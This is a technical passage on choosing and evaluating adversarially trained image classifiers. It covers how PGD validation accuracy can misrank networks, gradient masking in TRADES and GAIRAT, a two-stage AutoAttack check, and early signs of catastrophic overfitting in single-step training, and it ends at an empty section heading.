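Momentum updates the weights using a running average of past gradients, and the Nesterov version computes the gradient slightly ahead of the current weights. ReLU sets negative values in the network to zero, and Softplus is a smooth approximation of it. A second optimizer tied with ordinary momentum under AutoAttack. The TRADES comparison used a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a weight decay of 0.0002. With a weight decay of 0.0005, the regret was only 0.03 points. On ResNet-18, label smoothing of 0.3 gave the highest accuracy under both attacks, so the attacks disagreed about label smoothing on only one of the two networks.

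Differences this small can come from the choice of seeds, and repeated runs might remove or reverse them. The regrets were calculated from test scores at the checkpoints with the best PGD-10 accuracy, so they leave out any error from a small validation set. In these comparisons within one training method, selecting by PGD-10 accuracy captured the large improvements and lost at most 0.6 points on the small ones.

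The loss can be far greater when a sweep also chooses between training methods. Brooks and colleagues compared methods that try to move the network's decision boundaries away from the training images. From each sweep they kept the configuration with the highest clean accuracy and the one with the highest accuracy under APGD-CE, the version of PGD in AutoAttack. In the sweep for one method, DyART, selecting by APGD-CE gave a network with 33.24% accuracy under AutoAttack, while selecting by clean accuracy gave one with 0.01%.

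Choosing between methods by APGD-CE accuracy would have lowered AutoAttack accuracy by 33 points. A simpler method, which uses a rough estimate of the same distance, reached 49.26% under APGD-CE against 33.52% for DyART, but only 0.13% under AutoAttack. Brooks and colleagues tested only a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and their paper is inconsistent about whether they selected configurations on validation or test images, but neither problem could plausibly explain a gap that large.

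### Making a sweep cheaper

Mendes and colleagues measured how much a weaker attack can reduce the computation needed for adversarial training. The 2024 version of their paper covers 19,208 configurations and about 50,000 hours of GPU time. It uses a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a ResNet-18 on SVHN and a smaller convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Most configurations begin with ordinary training and then switch to adversarial training, so the learning rate, momentum and batch size can differ between the two phases. The other settings are the PGD step size, the share of training time for the adversarial phase and the share of attacked images in each batch.

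They tuned for three objectives: clean error, error under attack, and the average of the two. Allowing different settings in the ordinary and adversarial phases increased the number of combinations from 320 to 2,560. It reduced the best configuration's three errors by an average of 9%, 5% and 6% in relative terms. Where separate settings helped most, the adversarial phase had lower learning rates and smaller batches than the ordinary phase.

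To test faster training, they trained the same configurations with PGD-20 and with weaker attacks, then correlated each weaker attack's errors with those from PGD-20. On ImageNet, the correlations were above 95% for every attack. On the other two datasets, the correlations for PGD-5 and PGD-10 were always above 80% and usually above 90%. For single-step FGSM, they fell as low as 53%, on SVHN at the larger of two perturbation limits. The median saving in training time on ImageNet was 28% for PGD-10, 42% for PGD-5 and 54% for FGSM.

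Even when the correlation is high, results from weaker attacks are better for discarding poor configurations than for picking the best one. At a correlation of 0.9, the weaker attack's result leaves 44% of the standard deviation in the PGD-20 result unexplained, and at 0.53 it leaves 85%. Mendes and colleagues therefore used the weaker attacks as one source of information among several. Their search method, taKG, chooses each trial after predicting how much information a trial with fewer epochs or fewer attack steps would provide and how much compute it would take.

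Adding the number of attack steps to this search made it up to 2.1 times as fast as varying only the number of epochs. The largest gain was on SVHN, where the correlations were weakest. The search was 1.28 times as fast on ImageNet and took 22 hours instead of 32 on CIFAR-10. Varying only the attack steps worked less well than varying only the epochs. All the runs lasted at most 16 epochs, so these results may not carry over to schedules of 100 or 200 epochs in which robust overfitting determines much of the ranking.

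The experiments concern training attacks that require less compute. Mendes and colleagues did not check their configurations with AutoAttack or another stronger evaluation, so the correlations are not evidence that PGD accuracy ranks configurations correctly. If PGD accuracy overstated a configuration's robustness, a faster search would still find that configuration, only in less time.

A sweep over few settings may not need such methods. Duesterwald and colleagues tuned two settings, with 900 possible combinations, on a separate validation set of 12,000 images. Grid search, random search and a method that models earlier results all came close to their best after about 50 trials. The model-based search was usually the most efficient, but random search did better with only a few trials.

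### Whether a choice holds under other threat models

A network trained for one threat model often does poorly under another. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained at one perturbation limit lose substantial accuracy when the test limit differs. It proposes a single network that takes the limit as an additional input. In malware detection, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that PGD still evaded the detector every time after training against an attack called MalGuise. Training against PGD did not consistently help against MalGuise either.

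These results concern trained networks. Good settings could still carry over when used to train a new network for the new threat model, but there is less evidence on that. In Wu and colleagues' architecture searches, choosing by PGD accuracy at 8/255 instead of clean accuracy lowered accuracy at 3/255 by 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the mismatch did little harm.

TRADES did much worse than plain PGD training when Rice and colleagues switched from an ℓ∞ to an ℓ2 limit. They found no published TRADES settings for ℓ2 training on CIFAR-10, so they reused the network and learning-rate schedule that had worked best for ℓ∞, with the attack settings from their own ℓ2 experiments. The best TRADES checkpoint had a robust error of 53.6%, against 28.4% for plain PGD training. Under the ℓ∞ limit, the two methods had been within two points of each other. Poorly suited settings are a likely cause, but Rice and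 colleagues did not test this by retuning TRADES for ℓ2.

The best settings can also depend on what the attacker knows, even when the perturbation limit stays the same. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, studied two attackers who cannot see the network's weights. A transfer attacker builds perturbations on other networks and hopes that they also work on the target. A query attacker sends inputs to the target and adjusts them according to its outputs. For an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 8/255, the best learning rates were far apart:

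| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer attack | Accuracy under query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 84% | 49% | 15% |
| 0.08 | 95% | 0% | 29% |

Tuning the learning rate against the query attack would therefore lose 49 points against the transfer attack, while tuning it against the transfer attack would lose 14 points against the query attack. Zimmer and Karame attribute this conflict to smoothness. A higher learning rate tends to produce a smoother network, meaning its loss curves less as the input changes, so a query attacker needs a larger perturbation to cause an error. But the transfer attacker's own networks are usually smooth too, and perturbations transfer more easily between similar networks.

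The conflict largely disappeared when Zimmer and Karame tuned learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size together. They scored each of 100 configurations by its clean accuracy and by the lower of its two accuracies under attack, so a configuration could not score well by resisting only one attack. The configuration they chose had 87% clean accuracy, 51% under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. An adversarially trained network scored 18 points higher under the transfer attack and 38 points higher under the query attack. They did not tune that network's settings in the same way, so it remains open whether adversarial training involves a similar conflict. A trainer can still use the lowest accuracy across several attacks for PGD validation, with one attack for each threat model that matters.

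## When PGD rankings disagree with stronger attacks

PGD accuracy overstates robust accuracy, but this doesn't harm selection if the overstatement is about the same for every candidate. It is nearly the same for four CIFAR-10 networks that Pan trained with one single-step method, which differ only in the random seed. During training, a guard resets the weights to their running average if PGD-10 validation accuracy falls more than eight points below its best.

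| Seed | PGD-50 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.60% | 50.19% | 4.4 points |
| 1 | 54.43% | 50.40% | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 54.52% | 50.61% | 3.9 points |
| 3 | 54.98% | 50.60% | 4.4 points |

Choosing the network with the highest PGD-50 accuracy would select seed 3, whose AutoAttack accuracy is 0.01 points below the best. The two attacks rank the other three networks in different orders, but even the worst choice of the four would lose at most 0.42 points of AutoAttack accuracy.

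The result changes when the other candidate comes from a different method. LIET is a single-step method that removes label information during training.

| Method | PGD-50 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIET | 55.97% | 49.99% | 5.98 points |
| Pan's guarded method | 54.63% | 50.45% | 4.18 points |

LIET leads the other method by 1.3 points under PGD-50, but its accuracy drops 1.8 points more from PGD-50 to AutoAttack, so it trails by 0.5 points under AutoAttack. The standard error of the AutoAttack difference due to the choice of seeds is only about 0.13 points. LIET also trails under constraint relaxation, a second strong attack (49.93% against 50.44%).

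### Rankings in the FastAT benchmark

Pan took the LIET figures from the FastAT benchmark, which Pan and Yao published in April 2026. They tested each method's checkpoint, selected by PGD-10 validation accuracy, with PGD-10, PGD-20, PGD-50 and AutoAttack. They did not compute how well the attacks agree on the order of the methods, but their tables contain enough to do so. If $d_i$ is the difference between a method's two ranks and $n$ is the number of methods, the Spearman correlation (without ties) is

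$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

It equals 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Dataset | Methods | PGD-10 and AutoAttack | PGD-50 and AutoAttack | Regret of choosing by PGD-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.50 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 21 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.26 points |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 20 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.98 points |

Increasing the number of PGD steps from 10 to 50 barely changes the agreement with AutoAttack. On both CIFAR datasets, LIET is the most robust method under PGD-10 and PGD-50, but PGD training with weight averaging is the most robust under AutoAttack. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-UAP is the most robust under PGD-10, while LIET is the most robust under both PGD-50 and AutoAttack.

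A correlation of 0.90 mostly reflects agreement about which methods are poor. Among the eight CIFAR-10 methods with the highest AutoAttack accuracy, which are within 1.4 points of each other, the correlation between PGD-10 and AutoAttack is zero. (Among the top ten it is 0.45, so the figure depends heavily on the cut-off.)

For 19 of the 21 methods on CIFAR-10, the gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack accuracy is between 2.0 and 6.3 points. The exceptions are ELLE, at 14.7 points, and SSAT, at 13.1. ELLE's AutoAttack accuracy has a standard deviation of 25 points over three runs, so at least one run probably collapsed. SSAT's standard deviation is only 1.6 points, so its large gap is typical of the method. SSAT leads plain PGD training by 5.2 points under PGD-50 (51.46% against 46.31%) but trails it by 6.0 points under AutoAttack (38.33% against 44.33%).

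Pan's later paper reports a much higher agreement between PGD and AutoAttack, 0.984, but for rankings of images rather than methods. For each network, Pan scored how well 500 validation images held up under AutoAttack and under PGD-20 with five restarts, then compared the two orderings. Networks can still change rank when these orderings agree perfectly. Suppose that, for each of two networks, both attacks sort ten images from easiest to hardest in the same order. Under PGD, the first network withstands the attack on the seven easiest images and the second on the six easiest. Under AutoAttack, the first withstands it on four and the second on five, so the ranking of the networks reverses.

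### How gradient masking misleads PGD

The gap is largest in networks with masked gradients. PGD can then fail on an image in the following way:

1. The attack computes the gradient at its starting point, which describes how the loss changes only very close to that point.
2. It moves every pixel value by one step in the direction that should raise the loss.
3. On a jagged loss surface, the loss rises briefly and then falls again, so the next gradient points somewhere else and later steps partly undo earlier ones.
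4. The attack ends at a perturbation that the network still labels correctly, and the validation score counts the image as robust, although another allowed perturbation would change the label.
5. If this happens on enough images, the checkpoint gets the highest score of the run and the trainer keeps it.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) plotted the loss along the gradient direction for several networks. The loss rose quickly and stayed high in an undefended network, and rose slowly in a robust one. In networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply near the image and then dropped.

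Gomes also attacked 11 published CIFAR-10 defences with several methods, including SPSA, which uses only the network's outputs. The table shows the two defences with clear signs of masking and the network from Gowal and colleagues, which was the most robust under AutoAttack.

| Defence | PGD, 8/255 | PGD, 16/255 | SPSA, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 39.0% |
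| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 61.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |
| Gowal and colleagues | 65.0% | 37.0% | 70.0% | 61.5% |

Choosing by PGD accuracy would pick Adversarial Interpolation, with a regret of 22.5 points. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, so Gomes probably used only 200 images, but sampling error cannot explain a difference that large.

Doubling the perturbation limit exposes the problem without a new attack. It lowers the PGD accuracy of Gowal and colleagues' network by 28 points but that of Adversarial Interpolation by only 3.5. With no limit, PGD should succeed on every image, because it could turn them all the same plain grey, yet Adversarial Interpolation still had 4% accuracy. SPSA did not expose either defence. It estimates gradients from small random changes to the input, and a jagged loss surface probably makes those estimates unreliable too. An attack that doesn't use the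 network's own gradients can therefore still fail to detect masking.

Label smoothing, a common training setting, can also cause masking. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined it with single-step training that starts from random noise of up to six times the perturbation limit. Their ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 on CIFAR-10 was 0% without label smoothing and about 75% with a smoothing factor of 0.75, which sets the targets to 25% for the correct class and 8.3% for each of the others. They attribute the increase to masking. Selecting the smoothing factor by PGD validation accuracy would have led to one of the most misleading settings.

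The effect was much weaker when Naseer and colleagues trained with a ten-step attack. That fits the earlier results for PGD training, where choosing label smoothing by PGD-10 lost at most 0.29 points under AutoAttack. In the FastAT benchmark, most single-step methods have a gap of 4.5 to 6.3 points, compared with 3.7 for PGD training with weight averaging. Pan and Yao's smoothing factor of 0.4 may contribute to this difference, but nobody has trained the same methods without it to check.

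### Overestimated robustness in TRADES

Masking can also appear in a standard multi-step method with ordinary settings. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained ResNet-18 networks with a ten-step attack and a limit of 8/255. They measured PGD-10 accuracy on validation images after every epoch and kept the best checkpoint. By default, they used CIFAR-100, β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. With these settings, some random seeds gave normal networks and others gave networks that Li and colleagues call unstable. They measured one of each:

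| Attack | Regular network | Unstable network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.63% | 55.93% |
| PGD-10 | 24.41% | 28.72% |
| APGD-CE | 23.93% | 19.24% |
| APGD-DLR | 21.28% | 18.85% |
| FAB | 21.67% | 19.20% |
| Square Attack | 24.26% | 12.15% |
| AutoAttack (all four) | 20.27% | 10.42% |

PGD-10 accuracy and clean accuracy both favor the unstable network, and selecting by either gives a regret of 9.9 points. Square Attack accounts for most of the difference between the networks. It uses no gradients, so it has less information than the other three attacks and should be the weakest, as it is against the regular network. But it is by far the strongest against the unstable network, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

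APGD-CE alone would have ranked these two networks correctly. It lowers the unstable network's accuracy from 28.72% to 19.24%, which removes about half of the overestimate. A longer and better-tuned gradient attack can therefore catch this kind of masking, even if it still overestimates the network's robustness.

#### Settings that make it more likely

Li and colleagues then repeated the training with different settings and counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least eight points higher than its accuracy under Square Attack. On CIFAR-100, these were the numbers of unstable runs out of ten:

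| Batch size and learning rate | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128, 0.01 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 128, 0.05 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 128, 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 256, 0.1 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 512, 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Masking is more likely with a small β, small batches, a high learning rate or many classes. With a batch size of 256 and β = 3, none of six runs on CIFAR-10 (ten classes) was unstable, compared with seven of ten on CIFAR-100 and all three on Tiny-ImageNet (200 classes). Three runs are too few to tell whether Tiny-ImageNet is worse than CIFAR-100.

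All of these runs used a constant learning rate, which is unusual in practice. Li and colleagues also trained three networks for each β on CIFAR-100 with the usual cuts at epochs 100 and 150:

| β | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.73% | 28.80% | 4.82% |
| 3 | 58.60% | 28.49% | 22.86% |
| 6 | 55.72% | 29.40% | 24.40% |

Trainers need PGD validation accuracy to choose between candidates in sweeps like this one, but here it barely distinguishes them. The three averages are within a point of each other under PGD-10 and almost 20 points apart under AutoAttack. The right choice, β = 6, has the highest PGD-10 average. But PGD-10 accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.8 points across the runs with β = 1, so in a sweep with one run per value, β = 1 would score higher than β = 6 more than one time in three.

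A score that weights clean and PGD accuracy equally does even worse. It is 45.8 for β = 1 and 42.6 for β = 6, so it would select the β = 1 network, which has less than 5% accuracy under AutoAttack.

#### The cause

Li and colleagues suggest that the network learns to make its gradients uninformative, which defeats the attack used in TRADES training. That attack perturbs an image to push the network's output away from its output on the clean image. To test this explanation, they kept the TRADES loss but generated the training images with ordinary PGD. The gap between PGD-10 and AutoAttack accuracy was then a normal 4.2 points, but clean accuracy fell from 53.4% to 50.3%.

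They also measured how far the validation attack was from finishing its search. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the last perturbation $\delta$, with components $g_j$ and $\delta_j$ for each pixel value. The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is

$$\mathrm{FOSC} = \sum_j \left( \epsilon |g_j| - \delta_j g_j \right)$$

It estimates how much the loss could still rise if the loss were linear in the input. With a limit of 8/255, a pixel perturbed by 3/255 with a positive gradient $g_j$ contributes $(5/255) g_j$, because it could still increase by 5/255. If the pixel were already at 8/255, it would contribute nothing.

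In one unstable run, FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102, while PGD-10 validation accuracy fluctuated only slightly. At about the same time, the network's accuracy on attacked training images approached its accuracy on clean ones and exceeded it in some epochs. A working attack should never make images easier to classify, so comparing these two accuracies provides a useful warning without running another attack. However, FOSC does not detect masking caused by vanishing gradients, because it also approaches zero when every $g_j$ does.

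#### The proposed remedy

Some unstable runs recovered by themselves. In one of them, clean training accuracy dipped slightly at epoch 142 while FOSC fell to almost zero. Li and colleagues think that a difficult batch caused a large weight update, which moved the network out of the jagged region. Their remedy tries to trigger the same recovery:

1. After every epoch, compute FOSC during the PGD-10 validation attack, which adds almost no computation.
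2. If FOSC is above a threshold, exclude that checkpoint from selection.
3. Add Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of the next epoch.

On the seeds that had produced unstable networks, this raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as in regular runs (20.09%). PGD-10 accuracy fell from 27.63% to 24.50%, so the repaired networks look worse on the criterion most trainers use. The published comparison covers one combination of settings on CIFAR-100 and does not separate the effect of the noise from that of excluding checkpoints. Excluding them is still worthwhile, because a run that becomes unstable at epoch 102 has about a hundred earlier checkpoints to choose from.

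Another technique, training the network to tolerate small changes to its weights, did not help. With β = 3, all ten runs that used it were unstable, compared with seven of ten without it. Raising β to 6 is an easier way to get a sound TRADES network than adding noise, and it also gave the best AutoAttack accuracy in the runs with learning-rate cuts.

### GAIRAT

A new training method can also look better than it is because PGD both selects and evaluates its checkpoints. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, introduced GAIRAT, which gives more weight to training images that are easy to attack. (This is a different group from the one behind TRADES.) If PGD needs $\kappa$ of at most $K$ steps to make the network mislabel an image, the weight of that image's loss is

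$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\left(\lambda + 5(1 - 2\kappa/K)\right)}{2}$$

before normalization within the batch. In their main experiment $\lambda$ was 0 and $K$ was 10. An image that the network mislabels without any attack has a weight of almost 1, one that needs five steps has 0.5, and one that survives all ten has less than 0.0001. After epoch 60, when the weighting begins, the network thus learns almost nothing from images on which PGD fails.

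In one comparison on CIFAR-10, Wide ResNets were trained with GAIRAT and with plain adversarial training, and the checkpoint with the highest PGD-20 accuracy on the test images was kept for each. GAIRAT reached 57.81%, compared with 51.96% for plain adversarial training. At the last checkpoint, GAIRAT had 53.76% and plain adversarial training had 46.73%. Increasing the number of PGD steps to 100 hardly changed the result, so the attack appeared to have converged.

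In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) retrained GAIRAT on CIFAR-10 and multiplied its logits by ten while PGD computed the perturbations. GAIRAT's accuracy under this attack was only 43.89%. The same scaling weakened PGD against plain adversarial training, where it worked best on the original logits. When each method is attacked at the scale that works best against it, GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead of plain adversarial training to almost three points behind. The comparison is rough because the figures for the two methods come from separately trained networks.

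The form of the cross-entropy gradient suggests why the change helps. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, then

$$\nabla_x \ell = \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \left( \nabla_x z_i - \nabla_x z_y \right)$$

Each term points towards one wrong class. If the logits are small, the wrong classes have similar probabilities, and the attack moves in a compromise direction that may not reach any of them. For example, two wrong classes whose logits differ by 0.2 have probabilities in a ratio of 1.2 to 1. Multiplying the logits by ten raises the ratio to 7.4 to 1, so the attack moves mostly towards the more probable class. In the defence that Croce and Hein tested, the logits were instead too large, and dividing them helped. A trainer can avoid guessing the right scale by using a loss that does not depend on it, such as the one in APGD-DLR.

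Hitaj and colleagues did not run AutoAttack. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues give an AutoAttack result only for a GAIRAT variant that also uses 500,000 extra images and a second training attack. It reached 59.64%, while the method it builds on reached 59.53% with the same images. Gomes tested what appear to be the same two networks and found that the GAIRAT variant led by 7.5 points under PGD (66.5% against 59.0%) but by only 1.5 under AutoAttack. The ranking did not reverse, but most of the lead disappeared.

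### A two-stage check

A trainer can keep PGD for the hundreds of checkpoints in a sweep and use a stronger attack on only a few of them:

1. Score every checkpoint with PGD-10 on the validation images and take the best one from each run.
2. Shortlist the runs whose best scores are within about two points of the top.
3. Run AutoAttack on the same validation images for each network on the shortlist.
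4. Reject any network whose gap is much larger than that of the others, and choose among the rest by AutoAttack accuracy.
5. Test the chosen network once on the test set.

Taking one checkpoint per run prevents a single masked run from filling the shortlist. The two-point margin comes from the FastAT results, where the most robust method on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack ranked seventh under PGD-10, 1.6 points behind the leader. A shortlist of the top three would have given a regret of 0.50 points on CIFAR-10 and none on the other two datasets.

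The third step should use validation images because its result can change the decision.

The compute needed depends mainly on how many images the network still labels correctly under attack. The following estimates assume 1,000 validation images, of which the network labels 800 correctly without an attack, 550 under PGD-10 and 500 under AutoAttack. They also assume that a query to the network takes a third as much compute as a forward and backward pass.

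| Second-stage attack | Passes per network | Epochs of PGD-10 training |
|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | 80,000 | 0.15 |
| APGD-CE and targeted APGD-DLR | 530,000 | 1.0 |
| Square Attack, on images that survive PGD-10 | up to 920,000 | 1.7 |
| Full AutoAttack | 1,800,000 | 3.4 |

Running full AutoAttack on a shortlist of five checkpoints takes as much computation as 17 epochs of training, or 8% of a 200-epoch run. Running it on all 200 checkpoints would take more than three times as much computation as the training itself.

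Running both APGD attacks is usually a good compromise. On Pan's networks, accuracy under the two attacks combined was within 0.02 points of accuracy under full AutoAttack, and the pair would also have ranked Li and colleagues' two networks correctly. APGD-CE alone is too risky, since it greatly overestimated the robustness of one of the methods that Brooks and colleagues tested. Square Attack alone can reveal gradient masking but is too weak to rank networks that don't have it.

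With 1,000 images, the second stage works better for rejecting bad networks than for choosing between good ones. Its standard error is about one point, so it can easily detect the ten-point difference between Li and colleagues' networks but cannot settle the half-point difference between LIET and Pan's method.

If a trainer can't afford the second stage for every sweep, some cheaper measurements can show when it is needed:

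| Measurement | Healthy example | Suspicious example |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 accuracy with the same settings and another seed (TRADES) | 24.4% | 28.7% |
| Square Attack accuracy minus PGD-10 accuracy (TRADES) | −0.2 points | −16.6 points |
| Fall in PGD accuracy when the limit doubles (published defences) | 28.0 points | 3.5 points |
| Fall from PGD-20 to PGD-40 with five restarts (TRADES, without and with GAIRAT's weighting) | 2.1 points | 6.6 points |

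Other reasons to run the stronger attack are higher accuracy on attacked training images than on clean ones, a sudden rise in FOSC, and training choices that have caused masking before. These choices include a small β in TRADES, strong label smoothing with single-step training, and a loss that gives some images almost no weight.

PGD may still overestimate the robustness of a network that passes these checks. GAIRAT without TRADES lost only 2.2 points between PGD-20 and the longer attack with restarts, but rescaling its logits lowered its accuracy by about ten points. A network that beats its competitors by several points under PGD therefore needs the second stage even if nothing else looks wrong. If it fails, the trainer can repeat the second stage on an earlier checkpoint from the same run before retraining with other settings.

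## Sudden collapse in single-step training

A single-step training run can lose nearly all its robustness in less than an epoch. The network still withstands FGSM, the attack it trains on, so the training loss looks normal. Wong, Rice and Kolter named this failure catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. Evaluating the network with PGD-10 after every epoch will usually reveal it. But Pan found two collapsed networks with good PGD validation scores, and the cause of one of those scores is still unclear.

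### How the training attack stops working

When FGSM starts from the unperturbed image, it changes pixel values only by the full ε, so the network never trains on changes between zero and ε. Wong and colleagues suggest that the network then learns to resist only changes of size ε. When they attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the perturbations tended to lie between zero and ε, whereas on a network that had not collapsed they tended to lie near ε.

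In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) showed the same weakness by attacking trained networks with FGSM at several perturbation limits. They trained a PreActResNet-18, a close variant of ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 once with FGSM and once with PGD-10, both with a limit of 8/255.

| Attack limit | FGSM-trained, under FGSM | FGSM-trained, under PGD | PGD-trained, under FGSM | PGD-trained, under PGD |
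|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/255 | 38.17% | 0.19% | 70.87% | 70.50% |
| 5/255 | 91.33% | 0.04% | 64.14% | 63.10% |
| 9/255 | 58.07% | 0.04% | 50.86% | 45.94% |
| 13/255 | 49.33% | 0.07% | 40.66% | 30.32% |

Robust accuracy cannot rise as the perturbation limit grows. The collapsed network's FGSM accuracy at 3/255 is 38.17%, so its robust accuracy at 5/255 can be no higher. Its FGSM accuracy of 91.33% at 5/255 therefore overstates its robust accuracy by at least 53 points. Trainers can check for this failure without PGD, because if FGSM accuracy clearly rises as the limit grows, FGSM is failing at the larger limit.

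Pan measured how little the training loss reacts. At 12 moments around a collapse, Pan followed a straight line from the averaged weights $\bar{w}$ to the current weights $w$,

$$w(a) = \bar{w} + a\,(w - \bar{w}), \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

and repeated the training attack at each point. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its level along every line. On the six lines from after the collapse, PGD-10 accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value. Gradient descent on this loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back.

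### Stopping when PGD accuracy drops

Wong and colleagues detected collapse by running PGD-5 on one batch of 128 training images after every epoch. If accuracy suddenly dropped, they stopped and kept the network from before the drop. At 45% accuracy, an estimate from 128 images has a standard error of 4.4 points, which is too small to hide a fall to zero. Training images are good enough here because the network loses its robustness on them too.

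The experiments tested the rule on two versions of FGSM training that collapse and compared them with one that does not. The figures are averages over three seeds on CIFAR-10, and the final attack is PGD-50 with ten restarts.

| FGSM training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No random start | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| No random start, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
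| Random start, step of 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |

Stopping early saved usable networks, but they were six to seven points less robust than the network that never collapsed. The stopped networks had trained for only about two thirds of the normal time, and their low clean accuracy suggests that they had not finished learning.

A random start with a step of 10/255 does not reliably prevent collapse, although it appeared to in 2020. Teymourian and colleagues later trained four architectures with this method. Average PGD-10 accuracy was 47.16% on the PreActResNet-18, the architecture that Wong and colleagues had used, but 31.00% on a SENet-18, 15.95% on a ResNet-18 and 0.06% on a Wide ResNet. The SENet-18 and ResNet-18 results have standard deviations of about 22 points, so some of those runs collapsed and others did not.

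The trainer can switch to a stronger training attack instead of stopping. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a method that tests the model on a random validation batch every 20 training batches and, after a large enough drop in robust accuracy, trains with PGD-10 for a while. Such frequent testing catches a collapse sooner than testing once per epoch, but it takes more computation. If the test is PGD-10 on a batch of the usual size, it adds about 25% to the computation of single-step training.

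### PGD-10 and PGD-3 during a collapse

Pan repeated FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with three seeds, and all three runs collapsed between epochs 19 and 21. PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images fell from 45% to 0.5%. Checkpoints saved every 25 batches showed that the fall took about 75 batches, or a fifth of an epoch. Testing once per epoch therefore detects a collapse only after it has happened.

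While PGD-10 accuracy collapsed, accuracy under PGD-3, which takes three steps of 2/255, rose to 86%. Selecting checkpoints by PGD-3 accuracy would have favoured the collapsed network over every healthy one. Results from Teymourian and colleagues suggest a possible reason. In their collapsed network, FGSM accuracy dropped sharply at a limit of 2/255 but was high at 6/255, which is where three steps in the same direction would end. Pan did not test this explanation.

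Wong and colleagues detected the collapse with five PGD steps. Nobody seems to have compared three, five and ten steps on the same collapsing network, so PGD-10 is the safer choice.

Of the images that the model initially classified correctly under PGD-10, 16% failed at least 100 batches before the median image. On the clean versions of these early failures, the correct logit exceeded the others by a smaller margin (a median of 1.02, against 1.62 for the rest). Tracking these images separately did not detect the collapse any earlier than tracking the average over all images.

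### Signals that change before PGD accuracy

The most useful early signal in Pan's runs was the cosine similarity between the direction of the single-step training attack and the direction that PGD finds. It fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over the 200 to 300 batches before PGD-10 accuracy dropped. That is between half and three quarters of an epoch, so testing every 50 or 100 batches would catch the change, but testing every epoch could miss it.

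Pan found no reliable warning in statistics recorded once per epoch. Changes in the variance and autocorrelation of the accuracy curves preceded only 3 of 11 collapses in the FastAT benchmark. A widening gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy was also unreliable, because runs that did not collapse had gaps of up to 15 points.

Teymourian and colleagues propose a similar measure that needs no PGD. If $x'$ is the image after the random start and $\delta$ is the single-step perturbation, then

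$$\mathrm{PertAlign} = \cos\left(\nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x'), y),\ \nabla_x \ell(f_\theta(x' + \delta), y)\right)$$

The training attack already computes the first gradient, and the weight update yields the second with almost no extra computation. If the loss were linear between the two points, the gradients would be equal and PertAlign would be 1, and it falls as the loss surface curves.

In one FGSM run, PertAlign began to fall at batch 3,775, and FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated around batch 3,825. Those fifty batches are an eighth of an epoch at a batch size of 128, which is much longer than a training program needs to restore saved weights. Two older measures of curvature also changed at about batch 3,775, but computing them requires extra passes through the network.

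A lead measured in one run is weak evidence, and practitioners would still have to find a threshold that healthy runs do not cross. That threshold should depend on the run's own history, since the more robust of Durgule's two robust networks had a much lower gradient cosine than the other.

Other recent studies describe weaker warning signs. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, before a collapse, the training attack lowers the loss on a few images instead of raising it. But Teymourian and colleagues found that the share of such images rose only after FGSM and PGD accuracy had diverged. Both findings can be true if a few of these images appear early and most appear late, but the early ones would then be hard to distinguish from noise.

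*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) measures how much a network relies on features shared by several classes. The score fell to 2.1 after a collapse. The paper compares only epoch 10, the best checkpoint and a checkpoint from after the collapse, which is too few to tell whether the score changes before a collapse.

Whichever signal the trainer uses, they should monitor it until training ends. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that limiting the size of the weights reduced catastrophic overfitting, but that these runs could collapse again at any point.

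### Pan's reset rule

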